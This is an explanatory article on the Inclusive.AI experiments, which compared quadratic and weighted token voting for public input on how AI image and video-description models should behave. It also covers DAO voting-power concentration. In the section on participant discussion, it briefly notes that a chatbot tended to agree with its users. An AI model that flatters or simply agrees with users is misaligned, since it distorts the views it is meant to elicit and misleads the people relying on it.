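# Quadratic and ranked voting in the Inclusive.AI experiments on AI behavior

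## The Inclusive.AI project: who voted, and on what

Inclusive.AI is an online platform where people discuss how an AI model should behave and then vote on changes to it. Researchers at the University of Illinois, the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University built it in 2023 with money from OpenAI. They have published two experiments with it. In the image study, people from the Global South (broadly Africa, Latin America, Asia and Oceania) and blind people in the United States voted on how an image generator should deal with gender stereotypes. In the political video study, internet users in the United States voted on how a model should describe a presidential debate. In both studies, the researchers gave different participants different voting rules, then compared what they chose and how fair they thought the process was.

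A voting rule is one kind of aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into a single decision. Under the most familiar voting rule, "one person, one vote", each voter picks an option and the option with the most votes wins. The count includes what each voter prefers but not preference intensity, i.e. how much the voter cares. Suppose 100 users of an app vote on whether its AI should describe the faces in a photograph. Sixty sighted users are mildly against it for privacy reasons, and 40 blind users badly want it because they have no other way of knowing who is in the picture. The blind users lose 60 to 40, and would have lost by the same margin if they had hardly cared. They are a strongly affected minority, meaning a group that makes up less than half of the voters but has far more at stake than the rest.

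*Inclusive.AI*, an interim report to OpenAI by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, describes how Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, added a feature that used GPT-4 to describe pictures. The feature left out human faces and shapes. Nobody had asked the users about this, and blind people protested. A vote might not have helped them if sighted voters had outnumbered them. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), OpenAI's review of the ten projects it funded, reports that another team, Collective Dialogues, found a few people in every session who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. Because they were few, majority voting produced outcomes that they strongly disagreed with.

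One can reply that this is how majority rule should work. A small group with strong views may be wrong, and a rule that counts intensity gives extra weight to people who feel strongly as well as to people who are affected. The question behind the Inclusive.AI experiments is whether the affected people gain enough to justify giving that extra weight to both.

The team took its voting rules from decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group that makes decisions through software on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls) instead of through a board or managers. Members vote on proposals with governance tokens, which are digital units of voting power. The idea dates from the mid-2010s, and the first example, an investment fund called The DAO, lost $50 million in cryptocurrency to hackers. A more lasting problem, as Sharma and colleagues note in the interim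 report, is that DAOs commonly count one token as one vote, so rich members can buy enough tokens to decide the outcome. This is why some DAOs have become interested in quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same option costs more tokens than the last.

DAOs offered the researchers a set of voting rules already in use and a record of votes that outsiders can check. The blockchain itself matters little here, since an ordinary web server could count tokens just as well.

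### From a grant call to two experiments

On 25 May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* invited applications for ten $100,000 grants to fund experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Applicants could pick from a list of policy questions. One concerned whether image models should produce varied people or much the same person each time when a prompt, such as "a CEO" or "a nurse", leaves the person's appearance open. OpenAI judged applications partly on whether the process gave smaller groups a chance to influence matters of significant concern to them.

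The Illinois team won one of the ten grants. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences reported the amount as $110,000 for one year in its announcement, *OpenAI-funded project aims to represent underserved groups in AI development*. This is slightly more than the amount in OpenAI's call. Associate professors Yang Wang and Yun Huang led the project, and Tanusree Sharma, then a doctoral student, made it a central part of her dissertation.

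The team's original plan included a ChatGPT plugin and participants who were teenagers, older adults, people with disabilities, people of color or people from the Global South. Wang also spoke of testing ranked-choice voting, in which voters put the options in order without saying how strongly they prefer one to the next. The team instead built a website and recruited from only two groups for the image study. That study compared quadratic voting with weighted voting, in which voters split their tokens among the options. The papers often call weighted voting "ranked" voting, so readers who have seen the announcement can easily mistake it for ranked-choice voting.

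The interim report, which covered the image study, came out first. The political video study followed at a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society, as *Aligning AI with Public Values*, by Sharma, Potter and colleagues. The journal version of the image study, *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, by Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026), appeared last, in *Scientific Reports* in March 2026. By then Sharma was an assistant professor at Penn State and led the work from there, according to Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*. OpenAI funded the project and had some involvement in it. The conference paper thanks Teddy Lee and Tyna Eloundou, who wrote the company's 2024 review of the grant program, for their feedback.

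### What a participant did

After participants signed up by email, the platform first showed them a seed case, an example of AI output to react to. In the image study, this was a set of pictures that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E had made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO", showing the nurse as a woman and the CEO as a man. The platform asked participants whether they would want this presented differently (yes, no or maybe). An AI chatbot then asked follow-up questions until they had explained what they expected of such pictures.

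The political video study followed the same procedure. Sharma and colleagues interviewed ten journalists and media specialists to help choose a video, and settled on a six-minute clip of a 2020 presidential debate. The seed case was ChatGPT's description of the clip. The journalists had found such a description accurate but flat, because it missed the hostility between the candidates and their personal attacks. Ordinary participants said whether they found the description useful, then moved on to the chat.

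Participants then held discussions with one another. Those who did not know where to begin could use suggested topics, which for the image study the team had drawn from a pilot with 56 people in the United States and the Global South. In the image study, participants gave the chatbot scattered, isolated opinions, but in the group they wrote more considered replies and contradicted one another more. Sharma and colleagues suspect this is partly because the chatbot tends to agree with its user. In the political video study, people wrote more to each other than to the chatbot, and the group discussions opened with concern and debate, while the private chats opened politely.

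Participants in both rounds of the image study, which included pictures of nurses and CEOs, did not reject stereotypes outright. Several pointed out that most nurses are women, and wanted the model to offer several pictures to choose from. Participants from the Global South were more content with a middle ground between common and varied portrayals, while those in the United States wanted accurate output or an acknowledgment that it was inaccurate. Some worried about privacy if a model tailored pictures to the user. Debate viewers asked for fact-checking and some account of the speakers' emotions, and one proposed marking false statements in red and true ones in green.

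The discussion stage has two experimental weaknesses. First, every participant had access to it, so the data provide no way to measure its effect on the votes. In exit interviews, many participants in the image study said they had ultimately followed their own preferences. Second, each forum in that study was reserved for people with the same voting rule, so a persuasive remark in one forum could have shifted the votes there in a way that looked like an effect of the rule.

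Last came the vote. The ballot in the image study bore the title "Update Current AI Model" and had four options:

1. Keep the current model unchanged.
2. Draw on more information about the user.
3. Keep track of each user's preferences and apply them.
4. Attach specific flags or tags to requests.

The team drew these options from what participants had said in the chats and group discussions. They do not quite answer OpenAI's question, because none specifies what a nurse should look like when the user has not said. The three that would change anything concern how the model finds out what a particular user wants. Losing the vote therefore arguably matters less, since a user whose option lost might still get the pictures they prefer.

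The four options in the political video study came from 20 pilot sessions: keep the current model, provide more specific facts, integrate a user feedback loop, or analyze the speakers' emotions and sentiment. Voting stayed open for 48 hours. These options would change the description for everybody, so the vote comes closer to an ordinary collective decision. Participants did not put forward the proposal in either study. For the image study, Sharma and colleagues assigned the role of proposer to AI developers and left proposals from users to future work.

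At sign-up, a service called Web3Auth creates a wallet (a blockchain account) for each participant, and the platform issues voting tokens to it. When the participant votes, the wallet signs a message to prove where the vote came from. Snapshot, a voting service that many DAOs use, records the vote.

### Who voted, and in which arm

The team recruited participants for the image study through its own contacts and their acquaintances, its Facebook page and direct messages. Participants had to be adults who used generative AI and either came from the Global South or had a visual impairment. Each received a $40 gift card for about an hour. For the political video study, the team used CloudResearch, a commercial service that supplies survey participants, and paid $30. These participants had to be adults living in the US who used a generative AI tool. Of the 114 voters in this study, 51% were Democrats,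 22% Republicans and 25% independents.

Neither sample represents a wider population, and the image study's is the less representative of the two because it recruited through contacts first. Roughly three quarters of its participants were under 35, about as many held at least a bachelor's degree, and half used tools like ChatGPT almost every day. These figures are approximate, partly because the 2026 article repeats the interim report's percentages to two decimal places even though the number of participants had changed.

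The platform randomly assigned each participant to one of four arms in a 2×2 design, which combined two voting methods, quadratic and weighted, with two ways of dividing the tokens. Under equal power, everyone got the same number. Under 20/80 power, a fifth of the voters, in the role of early adopters, held 80% of the tokens. Participants did not know which arm they were in, although the voting page explained their voting method and showed their own voting power.

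| Arm | Image study, round 1 (Global South) | Image study, round 2 (blind, US) | Political video study (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting, equal power | 26 | 20 | 29 |
| Quadratic voting, 20/80 power | 24 | 19 | 30 |
| Weighted voting, equal power | 27 | 18 | 27 |
| Weighted voting, 20/80 power | 25 | 18 | 28 |
| Total | 102 | 75 | 114 |

In its call, OpenAI expected each project to engage at least 500 people, but the table lists 291 voters across the two experiments. With 18 to 30 people in each arm, only a large difference between arms would be distinguishable from chance.

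No arm used plain one person, one vote. The team considered adding single-choice or approval voting (in which voters tick every option they find acceptable) but decided against it because more arms would have needed many more participants. The experiments therefore compare two ways of counting tokens with each other, but not with what most people think of as voting. The image study had two rounds, one of them only for blind participants, so a sighted majority could not outvote them.

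Published totals for the image study differ. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, gives 235 users. The interim report gives 183 participants, 102 in the first round and 81 in the second. The 2026 article gives 177, with 102 still in the first round, so the reduction of six is all in the second round, the one with blind voters. Adding the 56 people from the pilot would bring the total to 239 or 233, neither of which matches the project page. None of the three sources explains the differences.

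### What became of the votes

The votes were not binding. OpenAI wrote in its call that the experiments were not meant to be, "at least for now", and that the specific answers mattered less than progress on the process. Most participants in the image study expected the team to put their contributions to proper use, but one disabled participant was "skeptical that developers will do the right thing" and named commercial needs and time constraints as likely obstacles. Some voters in the political video study had the same doubt, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that government guidelines and later audits would be needed to ensure that developers carried out the decisions.

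OpenAI has since collected public input in other ways. In January 2024 it announced a "Collective Alignment" team to gather the public's views on model behavior and build them into its systems. It also ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people while preparing a new version of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of that size. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec and sent them through internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest as wrong in principle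 or impractical. It worked only from preferences that participants broadly shared and left disagreement among them to later research, so a strongly affected minority would have had little to gain from the procedure.

The same study did record preference intensity, but differently from Inclusive.AI. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. The sign meant "do this" or "avoid this", and the size of the number showed how much they cared. Participants could give every criterion a 10, whereas a voter with a fixed budget of tokens has to take from one option to give to another. That trade-off is the main argument for using tokens. The researchers also published a condensed set of criteria that keeps at most four highly rated, compatible ones per prompt, and they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the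 participants.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits many changes in the Model Spec to public feedback. It counts deliberate efforts to gather "democratic inputs" as one source of that feedback, but does not trace any change to the Inclusive.AI ballots. OpenAI's own staff still give final approval to each update.

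## Choosing how votes are counted

Anyone running a vote on AI behavior must decide what voters put on the ballot and how to count the ballots. The Inclusive.AI team compared quadratic voting with weighted voting. The team often calls weighted voting "ranked" in its papers, although participants did not rank options in either experiment.

### What the "ranked" arms counted

In the method section of the 2026 article, Sharma and colleagues say they chose weighted voting because DAOs use it widely. Their description is almost identical to the entry for weighted voting in *Voting types*, the user guide for Snapshot, which recorded the votes. The guide lists ranked-choice voting separately. Elsewhere in the article, Sharma and colleagues call their method "ranked voting", "weighted ranking" and "preferential voting". Their paper on the political video study is also inconsistent, using "weighted"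 in most of the text and "ranked" in the table of results.

Even the correct name, "weighted voting", can confuse readers, because it often means that some voters count for more than others, as large shareholders do in a company. The chapter *⿻ Voting* in *Plurality*, a book co-written by one of the inventors of quadratic voting, uses the term this way. In the weighted arms of the Inclusive.AI experiments, a token counts as one vote no matter who holds it.

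The experiments did not test ranked-choice voting. In Snapshot's version of that method, an option wins if it has more than half of the first-choice votes. If no option does, the one with the fewest drops out, its votes go to those voters' next choices, and the count repeats until one has a majority.

Suppose two voters in the image study rank the four options in the same order: adding tags to requests, tracking preferences, using more information about the user, and keeping the current model. The first thinks tags would solve her problem and the other options are nearly worthless. The second sees little difference among the four. Their ranked ballots would be identical, but on a weighted ballot the first might give 97 tokens to tags and 1 to each of the others, while the second might give 28, 26, 24 and 22.

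Discarding preference intensity causes problems even when no minority is at risk. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule that uses only rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Posner and Weyl (2015) note in *Voting Squared*, a law review article proposing quadratic voting for politics, that the theorem does not cover quadratic voting because it uses more than rankings. Ranked-choice voting does have one practical advantage, which is that a voter can rank an unpopular favorite first and still have a say if it is eliminated, whereas in quadratic voting the tokens spent on a losing option are gone.

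The mislabeling matters because a comparison with ranked-choice voting could have shown what people gain by expressing how strongly they care. Voters in all four arms could express this, and the two methods differ only in how much each additional token on the same option counts.

### Adding up the tokens

Suppose the first voter puts t₁ tokens on an option, the second t₂, and so on up to the last voter, n. The option's total under each rule is:

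Weighted total = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Quadratic total = √t₁ + √t₂ + … + √tₙ

*Quadratic Voting*, an explainer from RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that promotes the method, shows how credits convert to votes: one credit gives one vote, four give two, and nine give three. The method is called quadratic because casting v votes for an option takes v² credits.

Here is a made-up ballot with the four options from the image study. Each of the three voters has 100 tokens.

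| | Keep current model | Use more user information | Track preferences | Add tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ben's tokens | 1 | 49 | 49 | 1 |
| Chloe's tokens | 25 | 25 | 49 | 1 |
| Weighted total | 26 | 74 | 98 | **102** |
| Quadratic total | 6 | 12 | **14** | 12 |

Tags win the weighted count by four tokens, almost entirely because of Ada. In the quadratic count, her 100 tokens give her 10 votes, while Ben and Chloe each get 7 votes for 49 tokens, so tracking preferences wins with 14 votes.

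This result fits poorly with the usual description of quadratic voting. Sharma and colleagues write that weighted voting can work against strongly held minority views, and that they added quadratic voting because it gives minorities more influence on issues crucial to them. In the example, Ada holds the strong minority view, and she wins only under weighted voting. When everyone has the same number of tokens, taking square roots helps an option with several moderate supporters against an option with one determined supporter.

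Their argument works better when some people hold far more tokens than others. A voter with 100 tokens has 100 times the weight of a voter with one token under weighted voting, but only 10 times the weight under quadratic voting if both put everything on one option. Snapshot recommends quadratic voting because it emphasizes the number of voters over the size of their holdings. This protects people with few tokens, but they are not necessarily the people with the most at stake.

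Snapshot also adds two steps to the quadratic count. After summing the square roots for each option, it squares each sum, then rescales the results to add up to the number of tokens cast. In the example above, the totals of 6, 12, 14 and 12 become 36, 144, 196 and 144. The share for tracking preferences rises from 32% to 38%, which the results page would show as about 113 of the 300 tokens. Squaring makes the lead look bigger but cannot change the winner, because the larger of two positive numbers always has the larger square.

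The guide's own example has Alice putting 9 tokens on option A, while Bob puts 4 on option B and Maria and John put 1 each on B. Alice wins a weighted count by 9 to 6. The sums of the square roots are 3 and 4, so B wins the quadratic count with 57% of the votes, which Snapshot's squaring turns into 64%. (The guide announces three voters and lists four, and gives the number of tokens as 14 in one line and 15 in the next. The correct number is 15.)

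Sharma and colleagues mention only the square root when they describe their method. The guide's formula, taken from a copy stored in April 2024, may also differ from the one Snapshot used when the participants voted. The exact formula does not affect their statistical analysis, which used the share of tokens each voter gave to each option, before any tally. It would matter to someone who publishes percentages from a Snapshot results page and wants readers to understand them.

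### How a voter would best spend the tokens

The two rules also give voters different reasons to spread or concentrate their tokens. Let u₁ be the value of the first option to a particular voter, u₂ the value of the second, and so on. Assume that one more vote for any option has the same small chance, p, of changing the outcome.

Under weighted voting, each token placed on the first option adds the same amount, p × u₁, to the voter's expected gain. If the voter values that option most, moving a token to it from any other option increases the expected gain, so the best ballot puts every token on the favorite.

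Under quadratic voting, t₁ tokens on the first option buy √t₁ votes, with an expected gain of p × u₁ × √t₁. One more token adds roughly p × u₁ / (2√t₁), which shrinks as t₁ grows. A voter should keep moving tokens from one option to another until the last token on each adds the same amount:

u₁ / √t₁ = u₂ / √t₂ = …

Since √t₁ is the number of votes for the first option, this means that the votes should be proportional to the values u₁, u₂ and so on. The tokens should be proportional to the squares of those values. For a voter with a budget of B tokens:

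t₁ = B × u₁² / (u₁² + u₂² + …)

Suppose a voter with 100 tokens values one option three times as much as another and does not care about the rest. Under quadratic voting, her best split is 90 tokens to 10, which gives the two options about 9.5 and 3.2 votes, a ratio of three to one. Under weighted voting, she would split the tokens 75 to 25 if she wanted her ballot to match her preferences, or 100 to 0 if she wanted as much influence as possible.

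The same preferences can therefore produce token shares of 90/10, 75/25 or 100/0. Sharma and colleagues compare average token shares between arms in both studies, so they could find a difference even if the voters in each arm wanted the same things. Taking the square root of each token amount in the quadratic arms before calculating the shares would turn 90/10 in tokens into 75/25 in votes. The quadratic ballots would then be comparable with sincere weighted ballots, but not with strategic ones.

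It is also unclear how many people would look for the best split. Under quadratic voting, the voter above would lose only about 2% of her expected gain if she divided her tokens 75 to 25, and 5% if she put all 100 on her favorite. Under weighted voting, the sincere 75/25 split would give her 17% less than putting everything on her favorite, so a self-interested voter has more reason to misstate her preferences there, if she notices the difference.

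The derivation treats each option as bringing a separate benefit. That fits a ballot of independent yes-or-no questions better than one where a single option wins. When only one option can win, a vote for an option matters only if it helps that option overtake another, and the voter gains the difference in value to them between the two. If every pair of options is equally likely to be in a close race, the value of a vote depends on how much more the voter values that option than the average option on the ballot.

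Four options might be worth 3, 1, 0 and 0 to the voter above. The average is 1, so on balance she gains nothing by helping her second choice, and she should put all her tokens on her first even under quadratic voting. If her second choice were worth 2, she should put about 84% of her tokens on her first choice and 16% on her second. If two options were clearly ahead, she should give everything to whichever of them she preferred. So on a ballot like the ones in the Inclusive.AI experiments, quadratic voting weakens the incentive to concentrate tokens but does not guarantee that voting honestly is the best strategy.

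### The original case for quadratic voting

Quadratic voting was developed for a different kind of vote. In Posner and Weyl's version, citizens pay money to vote for or against a single proposal. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9, and citizens can buy as many as they want. The government then returns the money to everybody in equal shares. If a town of 1,000 people collects $10,000, each person gets $10 back, so someone who spent $9 on three votes gains $1 overall.

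The main example is a park that 10,000 residents value at $100 each, while 11,000 residents would each pay $2 to avoid it. Majority rule blocks the park, although building it would leave the town $978,000 better off. If people bought votes in proportion to what they had at stake, each supporter would buy 50 times as many as each opponent, and the park would win easily.

Asking people how much they care would not work, because someone who would pay $10 for the park could just as easily say $100. Selling votes at a flat price discourages such exaggeration, but it lets the person who cares most outvote everyone else. Posner and Weyl imagine two voters, Pro, who would gain $1,000 from a project, and Con, who would lose $50. Votes cost $1 each, and each vote changes the chance of approval by one percentage point. A vote is therefore worth $10 to Pro, who buys many, and 50 cents to Con, who buys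 none. The project goes ahead even if there are more than 20 Cons, whose combined losses would exceed Pro's gain.

Quadratic pricing gives a different result with the same numbers. Buying v votes costs v² dollars, so once someone has v votes, more cost about 2v dollars each. Pro keeps buying until this price reaches $10, at 5 votes. Con stops when it reaches 50 cents, at a quarter of a vote, having spent about 6 cents. Pro has 20 times as much at stake as each Con and buys 20 times as many votes. Twenty-one Cons together buy 5.25 votes and defeat the project. This only works if people can buy fractions of a vote, because a whole vote would cost Con $1 and he would again buy none. If people vote with tokens instead of money, they need a budget large enough to divide finely.

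*Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018), a short economics paper, proves that no other kind of price has this property. If v votes cost v raised to some power a, where a is greater than 1, a voter who weighs costs against benefits will buy votes in proportion to u raised to the power 1/(a − 1), where u is how much the voter cares about the outcome. With a = 2, votes are proportional to u. With a = 1.5, a voter who cares three times as much as another buys nine times as many votes, and with a = 3 only about 1.7 times as many. As a approaches 1, the price becomes the same for every vote, and the voter who cares most decides the outcome. As a grows very large, everyone buys one vote, as in a one-person, one-vote system. Only quadratic voting, where a = 2, ensures that adding up the votes always gives the same answer as adding up what people have at stake.

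The proof assumes that everyone sees the same chance of one more vote deciding the outcome. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) show that this is strictly false once voters consider how others will behave, but that under their other assumptions the method still approaches the best possible outcome as the number of voters grows. According to their 2018 paper, the assumption holds approximately for almost all voters in a large population, and the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters. They also cite numerical work on smaller groups, in which quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few percent of the achievable benefit, while one person, one vote could lose nearly all of it.

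A wiki entry titled *Quadratic Voting* cites a formal result by Goodman and Porter that the method generally does not lead to the best policy except under restrictive conditions. The large-population result also assumes that voters' stakes are independent, that everyone knows how those stakes are distributed, and that voters are rational and indifferent to risk. The first assumption may well fail for people arguing about gender stereotypes or a presidential debate, since members of the same group tend to want the same thing.

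An older argument for the square root doesn't involve prices. Plurality traces it to the statistician Lionel Penrose, who considered how many votes to give someone with a larger stake. When many people vote independently, most of their votes cancel out, so 10,000 such voters have only about as much combined influence as 100 votes cast as a bloc. Giving 10,000 votes to a person with 10,000 times the stake would therefore give them far too much power, and 100 votes, the square root, would be about right. This argument also fails if the other voters coordinate or think alike, because their votes then stop canceling out.

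One objection to paying for votes with money is that rich people can buy more of them. Posner and Weyl defend the idea anyway, but Lalley and Weyl (2018) replace money with "voice credits". Each voter gets a stock of credits, which could be the same number for everyone, to spend over a long series of decisions. Voters still give something up when they spend a credit, because they can't use it later on a decision that matters more to them.

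The Inclusive.AI experiments kept the square-root rule but had only one ballot each, so a voter who barely cared had no reason to save tokens. Lalley and Weyl also prove their theorem for a choice between two alternatives, where people can buy votes for either side. Inclusive.AI participants divided their tokens among four options and could vote against one only by supporting the others. The theorem therefore does not apply to these ballots, and the case for using quadratic voting on them has to come from experience.

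### Whether people can use a quadratic ballot

There is some evidence that people can handle the basic idea of quadratic voting. Lalley and Weyl summarize experiments by Goeree and Zhang and by Cárdenas and colleagues in which participants did not behave exactly as game theory predicted, but their votes were roughly proportional to how much they had at stake, with some noise. The outcomes were much closer to the best possible ones than under one person, one vote. Lalley and Weyl add that early uses in opinion polling improved on existing ways of asking people about their preferences.

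The method's inventors wrote this summary, and Posner and Weyl had founded a company to commercialize the method. But Lalley and Weyl call its use in politics and corporate governance speculative and advise against it without more small-scale experiments.

Outside the laboratory, legislators in Colorado frequently use quadratic voting to set spending priorities, according to *Plurality*. The game *Civilization VI* uses a similar rule in its World Congress, where players spend 10 points of "diplomatic favor" on the first extra vote, 20 on the second, and so on. Both groups can learn from one vote to the next, whereas Inclusive.AI participants voted once, and many had probably never seen such a ballot before.

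In the image study, participants could ask the platform's AI chatbot to explain the voting method they were assigned. One person wrote that they had never cast a quadratic vote before and found it "incredibly intriguing" to give each item a weight. Another said that dividing up votes made them consider the strengths and weaknesses of each option, and measured their preferences better than "just true or false".

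In the political video study, one voter liked "the square thing" because someone with more tokens would count only by the square root of their holdings. That description is correct, which suggests that at least some people understood the rule. Sharma and colleagues report that Democrats and independents described the voting as easy and intuitive, while some Republicans and independents worried about its complexity. They warn against reading much into these differences because few people commented on this. Their summary also combines quadratic and weighted voting, so it does not show which method people found harder.

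Comments like these are little evidence of whether voters spent their tokens as they would have wanted to. A more direct test would be to ask people what each option is worth to them before they see the ballot, then compare their answers with how they spend their tokens. If someone who values one option three times as much as another spends 90 tokens on the first and 10 on the second, they have probably understood the rule. If they spend 75 and 25 instead, they may be treating the tokens as percentages. That split gives about 8.7 votes to 5, which understates how much more they care about the first option. Voters would notice this mistake more easily if the ballot showed votes next to tokens and updated both as they moved the tokens.

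## Dividing the voting tokens equally or unequally

A voter's influence depends on how many tokens they hold and how the platform counts them. The Inclusive.AI experiments therefore also compared equal holdings with a 20/80 split, in which 20% of the voters held 80% of the tokens.

### Why the team tried a 20/80 split

Sharma and colleagues write in their paper on the political video study that the split was meant to simulate the influence of early adopters. The founding team of a DAO often holds far more tokens than people who join later. An AI company that let its users vote could create a similar imbalance if it rewarded its first or heaviest users with tokens.

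Sharma and colleagues give a very different reason in the 2026 article on the image study. They write that equal voting power may fail minorities because the majority can outvote them. They consider unequal power particularly relevant when an AI feature helps an underserved group more than other people, as tools for people with visual impairments do. On this view, an unequal split, which is usually the problem in a DAO, is a possible remedy.

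The two reasons would apply to the same people if the early adopters were also the people most affected. Sharma and colleagues note that people with disabilities are often early adopters of AI, so extra tokens for an app's first users might well go to blind people. They might also go to investors and enthusiasts, as tokens tend to in DAOs.

The experiments did not test the remedy. The platform assigned people to arms at random, and Sharma and colleagues do not mention using need or experience to choose the favored fifth within an arm. In the second round of the image study, every voter was blind, so the favored voters had no obvious claim to more influence than the others. A test of the remedy would include both blind and sighted voters and give the extra tokens to the blind ones.

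### What the square root does to the split

Suppose 100 voters share 100 tokens. Under a 20/80 split, the 20 favored voters have 4 tokens each and the other 80 have a quarter of a token each, a ratio of 16 to 1. (This assumes equal holdings within each group.) If everyone puts all their tokens on a single option, the votes are as follows:

| | One person, one vote | Weighted voting | Quadratic voting |
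|---|---|---|---|
| Votes per favored voter | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Votes per other voter | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total for the 20 favored voters | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Total for the other 80 voters | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Favored voters' share | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The square root reduces each favored voter's advantage from 16 to 1 to 4 to 1. If the two groups back different options, the favored voters win easily under weighted voting and tie under quadratic voting. The other 80 voters would need to persuade eight of the favored voters to win a weighted count, but only one to win a quadratic count. Under one person, one vote, they would win 80 to 20 without persuading anyone.

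The exact tie occurs because 20% and 80% add up to 100%. If a fraction f of the voters holds a share s of the tokens, each of them has s/f times the average holding. Their combined quadratic votes are then proportional to √(f × s), and everyone else's to √((1 − f) × (1 − s)). For f = 0.2 and s = 0.8, both come to 0.4. The two are equal whenever f and s add up to 1, however extreme the split. One voter with 99 of the 100 tokens would have 9.95 votes, as many as the other 99 voters combined. Quadratic voting would thus reduce a 99% share of the tokens to half the votes, which is still a lot for one person.

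If everyone starts with one token and spends it on one option, taking the square root changes nothing, since √1 = 1. Any 20% of voters then have 20% of the votes under all three rules. An organizer who can give everyone the same number of tokens therefore doesn't need quadratic voting to protect people from large token holders, and has to justify it by its effect on how people divide their tokens among the options.

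The 20/80 arms were also much smaller than 100 voters, so a fifth of each was only four to six people. These people controlled the weighted count, so favoring different voters could have changed the winner even if everyone had voted the same way. The team's statistical tests avoid this problem by weighting every voter's percentages equally. They can show whether unequal holdings changed how people voted, which is a separate question from who controlled the result.

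### How concentrated voting power is in real DAOs

Most real DAOs are more unequal than the 20/80 arms. Researchers often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same voting power and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it. The 20/80 split has a Gini coefficient of 0.6, or 0.3 after taking square roots. Sharma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Future of Algorithmic Organization*, studied 100 DAOs formed between 2019 and 2023 and found an average of 0.79. Of the 91 DAOs they list figures for, 77 were more unequal than the 20/80 split.

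The average rises to 0.86 when the researchers multiply each voter's tokens by the number of proposals that person voted on. Some members vote far more often than others, and in many DAOs the large holders are more active. The researchers also calculated the smallest number of voters who could decide a vote together. The average was 36, raised by a few DAOs where power is very widely spread. In about half of the DAOs listed, ten or fewer voters were enough.

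*Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice*, an earlier study by the same group (Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), looked at ten DAOs more closely. Five of them appear below, with the 20/80 split for comparison.

| | Gini coefficient | Voters needed to decide a vote | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| dxDAO | 0.99 | 1 | 278 |
| Compound | 0.98 | 15 | 2,483 |
| BitDAO | 0.96 | 6 | 284 |
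| Bankless DAO | 0.70 | 268 | 3,234 |
| Proof of Humanity | 0.05 | 1,448 | 3,086 |
| 20/80 split, weighted voting | 0.60 | 13 | 100 |
| 20/80 split, quadratic voting | 0.30 | 21 | 100 |

Proof of Humanity is so equal because it uses one person, one vote. Members can delegate their votes, but the delegate gains only the square root of the number delegated, so 16 delegations add 4 votes. Most DAOs use a standard kind of token called ERC-20 to represent voting power, according to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025). People can generally buy and sell such tokens. In the study of 100 DAOs, voting power was significantly more unequal in those whose tokens had a market price.

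That study also includes CityDAO, which uses quadratic voting and had a Gini coefficient of only 0.25. Sharma and colleagues suggest that quadratic voting may have helped CityDAO become less concentrated over time. The evidence for this is weak, because the square root changes how many votes a member's tokens give but does not by itself move tokens between members. CityDAO is also a social project, and social DAOs tended to be more equal than investment DAOs.

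Large holders, whom DAO members call "whales", have influence beyond their own votes. For the 2023 study, Sharma and colleagues interviewed people who run or belong to DAOs. One said that many members don't read proposals and follow the whales who voted earlier. This person had also avoided voting against a proposal for fear of damaging their reputation. Others said that people who wrote proposals sought whales' support because a proposal could not reach the minimum turnout without them. In Compound, proposals from organizations and prominent members passed 89% of the time, compared with 50% for those from ordinary members.

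The Inclusive.AI experiments could reproduce little of this. Their large holders were pseudonymous participants in a single vote, with no reputation in the community and no power to make proposals. The 20/80 arms therefore probably understate the effect of concentrated voting power on a lasting platform, where the same people would hold the tokens from one vote to the next.

Some interviewees defended concentrated voting power in a young DAO because they thought it needed a strong core team at first and could spread power later. But voting power became more concentrated over time in five of the ten DAOs, including Compound and BitDAO. It became less concentrated in Proof of Humanity and Meta Gamma Delta, which both use one person, one vote. Sharma and colleagues caution that this does not make one person, one vote better in general, since Meta Gamma Delta had only 19 voters. An AI company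 that gave its early users most of the tokens still could not assume that the imbalance would shrink over time.

### Giving extra tokens to the people most affected

In their interim report to OpenAI, Sharma and colleagues propose giving underrepresented groups an amount of voting power that depends on the proposal being voted on. Their example is the Be My Eyes feature that left faces out of its descriptions. Under this approach, blind users would get extra tokens for a vote on face descriptions but perhaps not for a vote on the app's color scheme. The report does not specify how to decide who belongs to the group or how many extra tokens members should get.

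The affected group is fairly clear for face descriptions but much less clear for pictures of nurses and CEOs, where it could be women, nurses, blind people who cannot check the picture themselves, or people whose countries rarely appear in the training data. The image study recruited people by region and eyesight, and about 60% of its participants were men, even though the seed case was about how a model portrays women and men at work. Defining the affected group by gender would have given the extra tokens to different people.

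Whoever defines the group can therefore influence the result. If the AI company defines it, it could choose the definition that favors the outcome it wants. An outside body, such as a panel of disability organizations and user representatives, would be more credible, especially if it had to decide before anyone knew the options on the ballot. Such a body could still favor groups that are already well organized.

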